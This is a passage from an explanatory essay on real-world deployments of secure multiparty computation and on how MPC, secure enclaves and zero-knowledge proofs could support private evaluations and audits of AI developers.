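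Health authorities could use the totals to adjust the settings for when a phone issued a warning, and MITRE built a tool for estimating the effect of such changes. Not all of them could do this, and one asked for help for the "little guys" who lacked the staff to analyse the data.

The US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and *Successful COVID-19 exposure notification system shuts down in most states* (Powers, 2023) reported that most states stopped sending notifications that day. Apple and Google shut down the notification system itself on 18 September 2023, according to *Exposure Notifications*, a page by Wehealth, which developed one of the exposure notification apps. ENPA then had nothing left to measure, so it ended much as the beet auction had, because it was no longer needed.

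Apple and Google had themselves ruled out ordinary data collection by promising that nobody would learn who had received a warning. ENPA let them keep that promise and still give the authorities statistics. This is stronger evidence of a need for MPC than password checking is, although a less private system could also have counted notifications if the companies had allowed it.

### What has used Prio since

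ISRG turned its server into a general service called Divvi Up, and worked with Mozilla and the internet company Cloudflare on a standard protocol for such measurements. Its first regular user, in October 2023, was Horizontal, a nonprofit that supports human rights defenders, according to Divvi Up's *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders*. In the same month, Mozilla announced in *Built for Privacy* (2023) that the Firefox browser would use Prio too. Mozilla had already tried it in two experiments, according to @Scale's *Firefox Origin Telemetry with Prio*.

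Firefox splits each measurement between two servers, one run by Divvi Up and the other by Mozilla, and Mozilla combines the two sums. Users therefore have to trust Mozilla, which writes the browser, or at least trust that Divvi Up will not collude with it. The two organisations work together on the standard and do not have opposed interests as Danisco and the beet growers did. The arrangement mainly lets Mozilla avoid holding data it does not want, which was also Danisco's reason for using MPC.

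Divvi Up described support for Android apps in August 2024 and was still reporting on the project in 2025. It is unclear how much of Firefox's data collection went through the service by 2026.

### A valid value can still be false

A proof that a value is 0 or 1 does not show that the value is correct. A tampered phone could have reported a notification it never received, and ENPA would have accepted the report. The phone could also have put a 1 in every range, because the proof covered each value separately. The servers could not have required a single 1 per measurement, because the random noise sometimes gave an honest phone two.

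The proof limits how much each false value can change a total, but it doesn't prevent false values. If 500 of 100,000 phones send them, they can change the total by at most 500. The check for genuine devices made it harder for one person to pose as thousands of phones, but a genuine phone can still send a false value.

Limits would also have helped in Boston. An employer that entered dollars instead of thousands of dollars would probably have exceeded any sensible maximum, and the server could have rejected the entry without reading it. But limits would not have caught an employer that understated its payroll by 10%.

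Limits on the values participants can submit work best when there are many participants and few of them lie. They offer little protection when the result depends on a single participant, such as an AI developer reporting how much computing power it used for training, because a limit loose enough to allow the true value usually also allows a convenient false one. Limits also don't prevent participants from inventing entries when lists are compared, since an invented email address looks like a real one.

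### Inputs signed by somebody else

Lying is harder when another body already knows the true value. For example, if a tax office knows an employer's total payroll and signs the figure, the servers can reject any entry without a valid signature. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the data has changed.

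Checking a signature normally requires the readable data, which the servers must not see. The servers can run the check on shares, but common signature methods start by hashing the data, and hashing even a short record takes thousands of operations on hidden bits. The participant can instead supply a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden value has a valid signature, which moves most of the work to the participant's computer.

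Having the issuer sign the shares takes less computation. Suppose a tax office wants to certify a payroll figure of 840, and the arithmetic wraps around at 10,000. It splits 840 into 3,150 and 7,690, signs each number and gives both to the employer. The employer sends one to each server, which checks the signature on the number it can see. Each signature must also cover the employer's name, the year and a record number. Otherwise the employer could combine a share from this year with one from last year, and the servers would recover a meaningless figure. However, the issuer has to prepare the shares for this particular system.

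The issuer can also enter the data itself, as the Estonian agencies did. Students had no opportunity to change their records, so signatures were not needed to prevent them from doing so.

None of the deployments described so far is known to have checked an issuer's signature inside an MPC protocol. The closest example is a check in the exposure notification system, which took place outside ENPA's calculation. To warn others, an infected user entered a code that a health authority had issued after a positive test. This stopped people from raising false alarms, but it added to the authorities' work. Hankus noted that letting users report their own results reduced that work. It also meant that no outside body could confirm the test.

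A signed figure can still be false. An employer may have falsified it before the tax office signed it, or an official may have signed it for a bribe. Signed measurements from AI chips could also be false if the owner could tamper with the chip.

Participants can also leave out genuine records. If a company has twelve signed monthly reports and enters only eleven, the total will be wrong even though every signature is valid. The issuer can number the records so that a gap shows, but this works only if the servers know how many records there should be. Numbering also would not reveal business that the company hid from the issuer, because there would be no signed record of it.

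## What the lasting deployments had in common

Organisations that used MPC for years relied on shared interests, contracts and reputations for the protection that cryptography did not offer. The table compares ten of these deployments.

| Case | What blocked cooperation | Who ran the servers | Security model | Why participants would tell the truth | Output | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
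| Danish beet auction | Growers did not want the buyer to see their bids | Danisco, the growers' association, a research project | Semi-honest | A false bid could cost the bidder money | One price, and each farmer's trade | Ran yearly until 2015 |
| Boston wage study | Employers and third parties feared lawsuits | Boston University and the women's council | Semi-honest | False figures spoil an employer's own ranking | Pay totals by group | Still running after ten years |
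| Estonian industry survey | Company figures were confidential | Three member companies, one administrator | Semi-honest | Members wanted useful statistics | Sorted lists of five figures | Replaced after two rounds |
| Chrome password check | Neither side could safely show its list | Google | Blinding, but a dishonest server can give false answers | A false entry tells the user nothing about her own password | Yes or no | In use since 2019 |
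| Google's advertising measurement | Firms would not swap customer lists | The two firms | Semi-honest | False figures spoil the sales estimate | A count and a sum | Ran for years; status since 2020 unclear |
| Estonian student study | Tax secrecy law | Two state bodies and Cybernetica | Semi-honest | Agencies supplied the records | Counts, percentages, medians | Done once |
| Estonian VAT prototype | Companies feared a leak | Planned: tax board, traders' association, state registry | Semi-honest | Buyer and seller both report each sale | List of suspicious companies | Tax board built an unencrypted system |
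| Dutch bank risk scores | Privacy, competition and secrecy rules | The banks | Semi-honest | Each bank wants reliable warnings | A score per account | Pilots only |
| J.P. Morgan's order matching | Clients feared leaks | The bank and its clients | Malicious | The bank's trading rules | Matched quantity | In use in 2023; later status unclear |
| Exposure notification statistics | Apple and Google had promised secrecy | A US health institute and the nonprofit ISRG | Secret if one server is honest, correct if both are | Proofs limit each false value | Totals | Ended with the notifications in 2023 |

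Six of the ten stayed in regular use for as long as anyone needed them, or for as long as public information about them continues. The Estonian industry survey worked but lost its purpose, the student study was a single project, and the VAT and Dutch bank systems never went into routine use. The differences suggest seven conditions for a lasting deployment:

1. All sides want the result.
2. Nobody gains by entering false data.
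3. The organisations running the servers have opposed interests or reputations to lose.
4. The output is small, and the parties agree on it in advance.
5. The computation is modest.
6. Lay participants accept the explanation.
7. The law allows the exchange.

Ten cases are too few to prove that any of these is necessary, and each has at least one case against it.

### Wanting the result and telling the truth

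Google's advertising measurement is the clearest case in which both sides wanted the result. The shop learned whether its advertising worked, and the ad seller could show that it did. Each pair of firms ran the protocol about 1,000 times a day. The Estonian student study counts against this condition, because the tax board had little evident use for the findings but eventually supplied its records. A reluctant participant may be enough for one study, but probably not for a system that needs new data every year.

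Many organisations see nothing to gain from MPC. In 2012 UaESMC, an EU-funded project on making MPC usable, interviewed 24 experts in six countries to find applications for it. According to the project's *Requirements specification based on the interviews* (2012), a representative of the Estonian dairy industry saw no need for MPC, because companies in such a small market already knew everything they wanted to know and were allowed to know.

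The beet auction is the best evidence for the condition that nobody should gain from submitting false data, since a dishonest bidder risked a bad trade. An MPC specialist interviewed for the EU project thought that MPC generally rests on the assumption that participants gain more from the computation than from manipulating it.

That assumption failed in a study of the 2024 US presidential election. Buxbaum, Tassis and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning on Web Browsing for Public Opinion*, paid nearly 8,000 people to install a browser extension that counted their visits to 517 popular websites. The extension split the counts into shares for three servers, which estimated how each state leaned. The first advertisement was open only to people from swing states, which gave everyone else a reason to lie about where they lived.

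The state that participants gave matched the location of their internet address in only 15% of uploads. Travel, or software that hides a user's location, may explain some mismatches. But 15% of uploads gave a postcode that did not belong to the stated state, which suggests carelessness or lying.

The researchers could check this only because they received the state each participant reported, and the participant's internet address, outside the MPC protocol. They concluded that the data were still usable, since people who stayed in the study longer were more often truthful and supplied more of the informative data. Although the study ran, it supports the condition, because an incentive to lie produced false data that MPC could not detect.

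### Finding somebody to run the other server

In the beet auction, the buyer and the growers' association had opposed interests, and each ran a server. Chrome's password check is a counterexample to this condition, because Google wrote the browser and ran the only server. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers are a similar case. Many split the key that authorises payments across several secure devices, which use MPC to sign. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) points out that a single company installs and maintains all the devices, and that customers cannot check whether it has split the key.

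These systems can last because they mainly protect against thieves and dishonest employees. Customers already trust the company. Independent servers matter when participants distrust the operator itself, but are hard to find in that situation.

Jones and Geoghegan (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, write that the search for an independent party to run the second server stopped most would-be deployments. They wrote for Divvi Up, the ISRG service that now offers to run that server, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But 14 years earlier, UaESMC recorded the same concern from an Estonian biomedical researcher, who was not convinced that the country had three organisations able to run the servers and certain not to work together. Two other interviewees wanted state data to stay within the country, which would narrow the choice further.

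ISRG has partly solved this problem by building a reputation for the role. It ran a server for the exposure notification statistics and now runs one for Firefox. The drawback is that more and more systems depend on the same nonprofit.

### Small outputs and modest computation

Chrome's password check had the smallest output, a yes or no. The beet auction's output was much longer, because Danisco had to learn what each farmer traded, but the auction still lasted. Agreeing on the output in advance therefore seems to matter more than keeping it short. Two experts in the 2012 interviews explained that the parties should agree on it because a researcher could word a query so that the answer revealed more than the rules allowed.

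Analysts often dislike being unable to see the data. The interviewee from Estonia's statistics office told UaESMC that the office needed to see all the data to guarantee their quality. The electricity exchange Nord Pool Spot also wanted to see all its clients' data, because running the exchange involved more than calculating a price. The Estonian student study supports their concern, since an analyst's coding error went unnoticed until it was too late to repeat all the calculations. MPC is therefore better suited to answering the same question many times than to exploratory research.

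The sums computed in Boston best support the condition of modest computation. The student study counts against it, because the team finished despite 16 days of computing. The election study also went beyond addition, training a statistical model on two weeks of data in about 70 minutes, though with only semi-honest security and all three servers in one Amazon account.

Simple calculations matter more when protection against cheating participants is stronger. De Viti and colleagues attribute the limited adoption of MPC partly to its overhead, especially with malicious security. In the table, J.P. Morgan's order matching and the exposure notification statistics have the strongest protection against cheating participants, and both do very simple calculations. Divvi Up's protocol is also limited to simple calculations, namely sums, counts and histograms, and a phone or browser needs less than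 a millisecond to prepare its shares. By July 2026 the service had processed over 4.5 billion reports from Firefox and other applications.

A cryptographer interviewed by Agrawal and colleagues said such specialised systems do better than general ones because the only known way to make these computations reasonably fast is to use many tricks, which the developer has to know. A company with an unusual question therefore needs a specialist, while a company that wants to count errors can use existing software.

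### Who needs an explanation, and who needs permission

Himmelsbach and colleagues say that choosing an easily explained protocol was a major factor in Boston's success. That simplicity persuaded business leaders, and wanting it was one reason the team settled for semi-honest security. Needing a protocol that participants understand can limit how much protection a system offers.

Chrome suggests that a lasting deployment may not need to be explained to its users, since they can benefit without knowing that MPC is involved. Few would recognise the term. In a survey reported in *Models Matter* (2024), 4% of 684 respondents said they were familiar with MPC, compared with 64% for end-to-end encryption. Fewer than 1% claimed to know "deliquescent security", a term the researchers had invented, so most respondents were probably not just claiming to know every term.

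Practitioners disagree about whether this is a problem. In an ACM Queue discussion, one participant, asked what holds back adoption, first answered "Users don't care." A data scientist told Agrawal and colleagues that it may be enough for users to trust the provider. Others in that study proposed certificates, or experts who would decide on the public's behalf. The people who need convincing are those who can refuse to supply data, such as an employer's lawyers or a ministry. Several of the experts interviewed in 2012 asked for real examples, and two argued that references from other users would persuade companies more than the mathematics would.

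The student study best supports the need for a legal basis, because the tax board released its records only after a regulator's reply, a code review and contracts. In Boston there was no such ruling; employers volunteered their figures, and the organisers relied on existing privacy law.

The law can also forbid disclosing the result itself, and MPC cannot change that. The dairy representative told UaESMC that competition law prevented companies from exchanging almost any information, and a Swedish computer scientist warned that cartels could misuse MPC. A Swedish expert on tax offices and state registries said Swedish law let the tax office either release data or withhold them, but did not provide for partial answers, such as whether someone's income exceeds a certain amount.

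A policy specialist told Agrawal and colleagues that MPC could resolve the tension between anti-money-laundering rules, which push banks to collect more data, and privacy law, which pushes them to collect less. The Dutch bank pilots have not yet shown this.

### Did MPC make the cooperation possible?

Often the work did not need secure multiparty computation (MPC). The Estonian industry association went back to open collection, and the tax board built an ordinary database once the political dispute was over. Massachusetts uses MPC on forms that its staff have already read. In Allegheny County, a secure enclave gave the same kind of answers far faster than MPC. Dutch banks jointly traced money across their customers' accounts by pooling coded records.

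The 2012 interviews suggest that this pattern is common. The Swedish computer scientist told UaESMC that parties can usually find a trusted third party, which is simpler and more efficient than MPC. Nord Pool Spot was such a party, and its representative said its clients had no real problem with this. Telecommunications companies already compared salaries through an outside organisation, and the interviewee from that industry was interested in MPC only if it cut costs. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) notes that an organisation may prefer a good-enough solution that satisfies privacy law to a complex MPC system.

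Boston is the strongest evidence on the other side, because it is the only one of the ten cases in which the organisers are known to have approached third parties and been refused. MPC avoided the legal risk the third parties feared, because no organisation had to hold readable data. According to the United Nations handbook, an organisation that can do its work without full access to the data carries less liability.

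MPC probably made the difference in Boston, although the university also brought cheap engineers, a good reputation and two years of persuasion. A different organisation offering the same help might have persuaded employers to trust it with readable figures, but it would have faced the legal risk that had put off the others.

The exposure notification statistics are the next best example, because Apple and Google's promise ruled out collecting readable reports. In the student study, tax secrecy ruled out handing over the records, although a cruder method gave usable estimates. In the beet auction, secrecy probably removed a dispute, but nobody tested the alternative. MPC is therefore useful in the narrow set of cases where holding the data is the obstacle and the parties cannot or will not remove it by changing a law or a promise.

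### How the published record flatters MPC

The people who build these systems also write most of the accounts of them. The Open Data Institute says it had help describing the Boston study from Kim Borman of the women's council, William Tomlinson of Boston University, and Andrei Lapets, one of the system's developers. They knew the project best but also had reason to see it as a success.

Interviews have a similar bias. All nine people who spoke to Agrawal and colleagues in 2020 already worked on MPC or related technologies, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. Even so, most accepted that much of the research had not gone beyond proofs of concept. The policy specialists were the most optimistic, while those trying to apply the research to clients' data were often frustrated by it. The 2012 group included many people with no stake in the technology and was more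 sceptical, but it gave its answers before much faster protocols appeared.

Abandoned projects usually leave no published record, especially if they end in discussions with lawyers. The Estonian industry survey and the VAT prototype are exceptions. In both cases, Cybernetica's own staff reported that the customer had chosen something else. Lists of deployments, such as the public one at UC Berkeley, cannot give a success rate on their own because they leave out the attempts that never became deployments.

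Some successful commercial systems probably also go unreported. *Demystifying Privacy Enhancing Technologies Through the Lens of Software Developers* (2024) notes that developers are sometimes reluctant to disclose how they use privacy-enhancing technologies, for fear of attacks. Unreported systems do not change the overall picture of low use. *Adopt a PET!* (2025), a study of 22 industry participants in Canada, still describes adoption as low.

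Six lasting systems out of ten would be a success rate of 60%, but if two unpublished projects had failed for every published one, the rate would be six out of 30, or 20%. Nobody knows how many unpublished projects failed. Jones and Geoghegan claim, from their own experience and without a count, that most would-be deployments stopped because they had no second operator. If they are right, fewer than half ever ran, and the share that lasted must be smaller still. An organisation planning a new MPC project should still expect its chance of lasting to be well below 60%, and lower again if it has not yet found an independent organisation to run the other server.

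## What the technique could compute for checks on AI developers

In a check on an AI developer, both sides have something to hide. The checker, such as a government safety institute or an independent auditor, wants to know what a model can do, what data the developer trained it on, how much computing power the training took, and whether the public is using the model the checker examined. The developer wants to protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. It may also want to hide its training data, its software and the size of its data centres.

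The checker has to keep its test questions from the developer. A developer that sees them can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and that model's score then means little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A checker who sends questions through the developer's online service shows them to the developer, and a contract that forbids keeping them may not stop them from ending up in training data by accident.

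MPC or a related technique could in principle help with four tasks.

| Task | Developer enters | Checker enters | Output | Closest system in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run secret questions on a secret model | Weights | Questions and marking scheme | A score | Chrome's password check |
| Find listed material in training data | Training documents | The list | Number of matches | Google's advertising measurement |
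| Add up computing power | A figure for each firm or site | Nothing | A total | Boston wage study |
| Confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Weights, and answers given to users | A fingerprint of the tested model | Yes or no | Microsoft's enclave service for AI models |

The systems in the last column resemble the tasks in who supplies the data and who learns the result, but the amount of computing can be very different. Chrome compares one hidden login with a few dozen hidden entries. A language model uses most of its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes, so a model with 70 billion weights does roughly 70 billion multiplications per token.

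### What a thousand secret questions would cost

The developer and the checker could each operate a server to run an evaluation under MPC. The developer would split its weights into shares, and the checker would do the same with its questions. The servers would run the model on the shares and reveal only the score.

In *FuseFSS* (2026), two such servers, each with a recent graphics processor, ran BERT-large on a text of 128 tokens. BERT-large is a 2018 language model with about 340 million weights. Assuming the paper's figures are in milliseconds and gigabytes, one run took about 3 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best earlier system of this type. The servers exchanged 2.4 gigabytes and used up 37 gigabytes of keys that somebody had to prepare beforehand. At that rate, a thousand texts would take 50 minutes and 37 terabytes of keys. Without MPC, one graphics processor would probably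 need a few seconds for all of them.

BERT-large only reads text, whereas most evaluations ask a model to write answers. Suppose a checker asks 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each, the answers are 200 tokens each, and the model has 70 billion weights, about 200 times as many as BERT-large. Suppose also that an ordinary server generates 1,000 tokens a second by processing many questions at once, and that the resources MPC needs grow in proportion to the number of weights.

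| Way of running the evaluation | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Secure enclave | Up to 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| MPC, if the servers can reuse earlier work for each new token | 18 days |
| MPC, if they have to start again for each new token | 4 years |

The MPC estimates are crude. Traffic may grow more slowly than the number of weights, since part of it depends on the number of intermediate results instead. But two organisations in different places would have a slower connection. At 400 megabytes per second, the speed that *FuseFSS* assumes for a long-distance link, sending the traffic for one BERT-large run would take 6 seconds. Malicious security would add overhead, and a leading model is probably much larger than 70 billion weights.

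Homomorphic encryption has not reached this size either. According to *ENSI* (2025), the largest known run of its kind processed 2,048 tokens with a 700-million-weight version of Llama 3, which is a hundredth of the size assumed in the table.

The enclave estimate is based on firmer measurements. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reported that language models ran 4% to 8% slower on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor with its enclave protections on. The loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, with a high overhead for short inputs processed one at a time. An evaluation can send its questions in large batches, so the low figures are the relevant ones. If the graphics processor has no enclave, the work can be split between it and an enclave in the main processor, but in *SecureInfer* (2025) this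 took about twice as long as using the graphics processor alone.

A checker who wants results within a week would therefore choose an enclave. An agency choosing between the two systems tested in Allegheny County would have made the same choice. MPC might still suit a small model or a few questions if neither side trusted the chip makers.

### Evaluations inside enclaves

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested the idea in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the test used public material instead of real secrets. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's questions. The enclave ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

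The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Copying the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives a running time of under two hours, which is consistent with OpenMined's more exact figure.

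The institute supplied the questions and the code that sent them to the model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and nothing ran until both had approved it. Beers and Toner noted that in every deployment of OpenMined's system until then, the model's owner could refuse any question. They recommended legislation for cases where an owner refuses important research.

In 2026 Google DeepMind let outsiders evaluate a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an independent auditor, used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry body that makes AI tests, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own questions about content harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation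 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, said that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the responses.

Both sides need evidence that the enclave will not leak their data. As it starts, the enclave computes a hash of each layer of its software and signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. Each side sends its data only after checking that the signed hashes match the ones it expects. The source code is supposed to be public so that anyone can rebuild the software and check that the hashes match. Trask and colleagues wrote that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would have to collude to break this protection.

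The two sides can also black out parts of their own code if a program confirms that the hidden lines use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The Gemini evaluation fell short of this design in several ways. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the model's software, because rewriting it to use only open functions would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not rebuild some of the enclave's system software exactly. The software ran on Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the report that showed which software was running. The company whose model was being tested could therefore in principle have vouched for software that AVERI had not approved.

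The pilot therefore mainly protected against accidental leaks and dishonest employees, much as MPC does for a company that splits its own login keys. Running the enclave in another company's cloud and having an independent service check the report would protect the evaluator better. Most of the researchers who described the pilot worked for Google or OpenMined, but they reported these weaknesses themselves.

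Scaling to larger models is another open problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, so their enclaves would have to exchange encrypted data. The 2024 team warned that the timing of these messages might reveal something about a model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also begun working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

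### Finding listed material in training data

A checker might want to know whether a developer trained a model on stolen medical records, or on papers about making pathogens more dangerous. The checker has a list of such documents, and the developer has its training data. Using private set intersection, the checker could learn how many passages from those documents appear in the training data.

LinkedIn built a system that does such matching on large lists, although for a different purpose. The company wanted to test whether its AI systems treated people of different races equally, but only about 6% of its US members had stated their race. For the rest, it used census tables to calculate the probability that a member with a given surname and postcode belonged to each of six groups (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias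 Measurement in the U.S*).

A privacy team held these probabilities, and a product team held the decisions its AI system had made about each member. The teams matched their lists and added up encrypted values much as in Google's advertising measurement.

Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of belonging to a group, and the AI system made mistakes about the first and third. The group's estimated error rate is (0.8 + 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 67%. The privacy team computes the encrypted result without learning which members the system was wrong about. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

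The privacy team also altered about 5% of members' self-reported races, so that nobody could be sure any one response was real. An approval process had to ensure that the product team included enough members in each test and did not repeat a test with only a few members changed.

Matching two lists of one million members took about 8 minutes, and two lists of 20 million took less than an hour. In the sample results, the system estimated that 23% of white members and 22% of Black members held senior jobs. LinkedIn left out the homomorphic encryption for these results to simplify the comparison, so they test the statistics but not the whole protocol. The estimates can also be biased, partly because surname and postcode predict race less reliably for younger people.

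A training set of ten trillion words, cut into 100-word passages, would have 100 billion entries, 5,000 times as many as LinkedIn's largest list. At LinkedIn's speed, the matching would take up to seven months on the same 200 processor cores. A developer has far more cores than that, so the calculation is feasible.

Deciding what counts as a match is harder. Hashes match only if two passages are identical, so a copy that starts one word later would be split into different passages, and none would match. The checker can solve this by entering a passage starting at every word of each listed document. This would still miss translations and paraphrases, and searching for similar passages would take far more computation. A match also doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a news article may quote a stolen document.

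Both LinkedIn teams worked for the same company, which chose the questions and held all the data. The protocol kept employees from seeing more than they needed. A developer and an outside checker would be more like the shop and the ad seller, and would have the same opportunities to falsify their lists.

### Adding up computing power

Computing power is a rough guide to how capable a model can be, so governments might want to know how much developers use in total. Each firm or site would enter a figure, and the servers would need very little computation to add the figures up, as in the Boston wage study.

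The sites would first have to use the same unit, such as the number of arithmetic operations, because a newer chip does more work per hour. A site with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ in 1,000 hours at full speed. Chips rarely run that fast, so the site would have to measure how many operations they actually performed.

Few firms train the largest models, so a total across firms could reveal a single firm's figure, as totals for small groups of employers could in Boston. A total across one firm's sites would hide more, since the checker would learn the firm's capacity but not where it was. But 1,000 small jobs and one huge training run can have the same total, and a government would probably care more about the huge run. The servers could instead find the largest of 1,000 hidden job sizes with 999 comparisons, which is still a small calculation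 for MPC.

This use doesn't require anyone to supply secret questions, but someone independent has to run the servers. Meta found three universities to run them for a survey of Instagram users in the United States. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes a one-question survey about race that an outside company ran. The protocol divided the information so that nobody had all of it.

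| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Survey company | Answers, labelled with random numbers | Instagram identities |
| Meta | The identity behind each random number, and the outputs of its AI systems | Answers |
| Northeastern University, Texas Southern University, University of Central Florida | One share each of every answer | Identities and readable answers |

To compare groups, Meta encrypted a measurement for each person, such as an AI system's output, and sent it to the universities with the random number. The universities computed the sum for a group, added noise and returned the encrypted result, which only Meta could read. The survey company deleted the original answers within 30 days of splitting them.

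The universities had reputations to protect and no evident use for the data, so they were good candidates for computing parties. But Meta chose what to measure, subject to approval by its own committee, and it also supplied the outputs of its AI systems. The universities could not check that people had actually received these outputs. The protocol protected the survey participants from Meta, whereas a check on computing power would have to protect the public from a false figure. Meta's announcement described the design at the start of the project and gave no results.

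### Which model gave this answer?

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and give the public a different one. Cryptographers call a version of this fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers and an unbiased one for its auditors. To detect such a switch, a checker needs to link the tested model to the answers users receive.

A commitment is the simplest way to link the tested model to the one that answers users. When the checker tests the model, the developer publishes a hash of the weights, and this hash changes if anyone alters a single weight. Users then need evidence that a model with this hash produced their answer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an enclave that signs the model's hash together with the question and the answer, and a service for the public could do the same.

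Microsoft's cloud already offers something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs language models in enclaves and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anyone can compare this list with the enclave's report. The checker would have to test each new version, and developers may release several a year.

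MPC is a poor fit for proving that a developer ran the right model. The developer already has the weights and can run the model alone, so no joint computation is needed. A zero-knowledge proof is enough to convince someone else that it ran the right one.

### Proofs of inference and training

To prove that an answer came from a particular model, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. It then runs the model on the question as usual and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights. Unlike an evaluation in an enclave, this method shows the developer the question, so it cannot keep a test secret from the developer.

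A proof has to cover every step of the calculation, so producing one takes a lot of computation. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) tested zkLLM, a leading proof system for language models, on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Producing one proof took 388 seconds on a single graphics processor, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. At that rate, producing proofs for 1,000 questions would take four and a half days. This is much less than the MPC estimate, though it is for a smaller model and a simpler task. The developer can also produce the proofs after it has answered the questions.

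Anchuri and colleagues proposed checking only a small part of the calculation. A language model has layers of artificial neurons, and each neuron computes a number from the numbers in the previous layer. The developer commits to all these numbers. The checker then chooses a random path from the answer back to the question, and the developer reveals the numbers and weights along it.

Suppose a neuron on the path receives the numbers 3 and 4, and its committed weights are 2 and 1. Leaving out a small final adjustment, its value should be 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. A developer that secretly used a cheaper model with weights of 2 and 0.5 would have got 8, and the checker would reject the answer because the committed weights do not give 8. If the value is right, the checker picks one of the two inputs, checks how the previous layer produced it, and continues back to the question.

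| | zkLLM | Lightweight proof |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the developer | 388 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond for each value revealed |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kilobytes | 3.4 megabytes |
| What it reveals | Nothing beyond the answer | Some weights and intermediate numbers |
| What it covers | Every step | One random path |

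The path test could distinguish Llama-2-7B from a version of it adapted for conversation, although their weights differed by only about 5% on average. The researchers also tried to forge intermediate numbers that would fit the committed weights, but failed on all of the roughly 3.5 million paths.

These tests cover a developer that substitutes another model, since the substitution changes numbers throughout the calculation. A developer that changed a single neuron would be much harder to catch. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of reaching that neuron, so the checker would need about 2,800 paths for an even chance of catching the change. The proofs for one answer could then total nearly 10 gigabytes. The researchers left protection against an arbitrary forgery as an open problem.

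The lightweight proof is therefore better for spot checks on millions of answers, where a dishonest developer would probably be caught eventually and penalized. It is also not zero-knowledge, so a checker that asked for enough paths could collect a substantial part of the weights, and the developer would presumably object. The researchers suggested wrapping each path in a zero-knowledge proof, which would cover far fewer steps than a proof of the whole calculation, but they have not built this.

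A proof of training would go further, showing that the developer obtained the committed weights by applying a stated procedure to committed data. It could also help with searching training data, because the developer could prove that the model was trained on none of the listed passages. Researchers have published such proofs. Anchuri and colleagues pointed out that a developer can tolerate a slow proof for something it does rarely, but they put the typical overhead of full proofs at 1,000 times or more. At that rate, proving a month of training would take more than 80 years on the same machines.

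### When the check needs a person or a laboratory

A proof can cover the whole calculation of running a model, but some safety claims also depend on something outside that calculation. For example, if a developer claims that its model gives no useful help with making a pathogen, a biologist may have to judge the model's answers.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) asks whether a developer could prove such a claim without revealing the confidential data. In the paper's model, a prover tries to convince a verifier, and both can query an outside source, called an oracle, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. The prover also has a secret, such as medical records or the structure of a new drug.

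Suppose a company claims that its secret molecule passes three tests. It has been proved that no method can verify every claim of this kind without revealing the secret. If a protocol could convince the verifier without the verifier testing the molecule, a cheating company could pick a molecule that fails, make up three passing results and follow the same protocol. The verifier would receive the same kinds of messages and would accept. To catch the cheat, the verifier has to run at least one test on the molecule itself, which requires knowing its structure.

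The result holds even if the verifier is allowed to spend much longer on the check than the original calculation took. It also holds for a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn something about the secret but must not be able to recover all of it. Debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, does not help either. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the other system and the judge together are in the same position as a single verifier.

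The proof uses a calculation designed to be hard, with test results that are completely random. Real test results have patterns, so a private proof may exist for some claims. The result also does not affect claims that need no outside source, such as the claim that the committed weights produced an answer.

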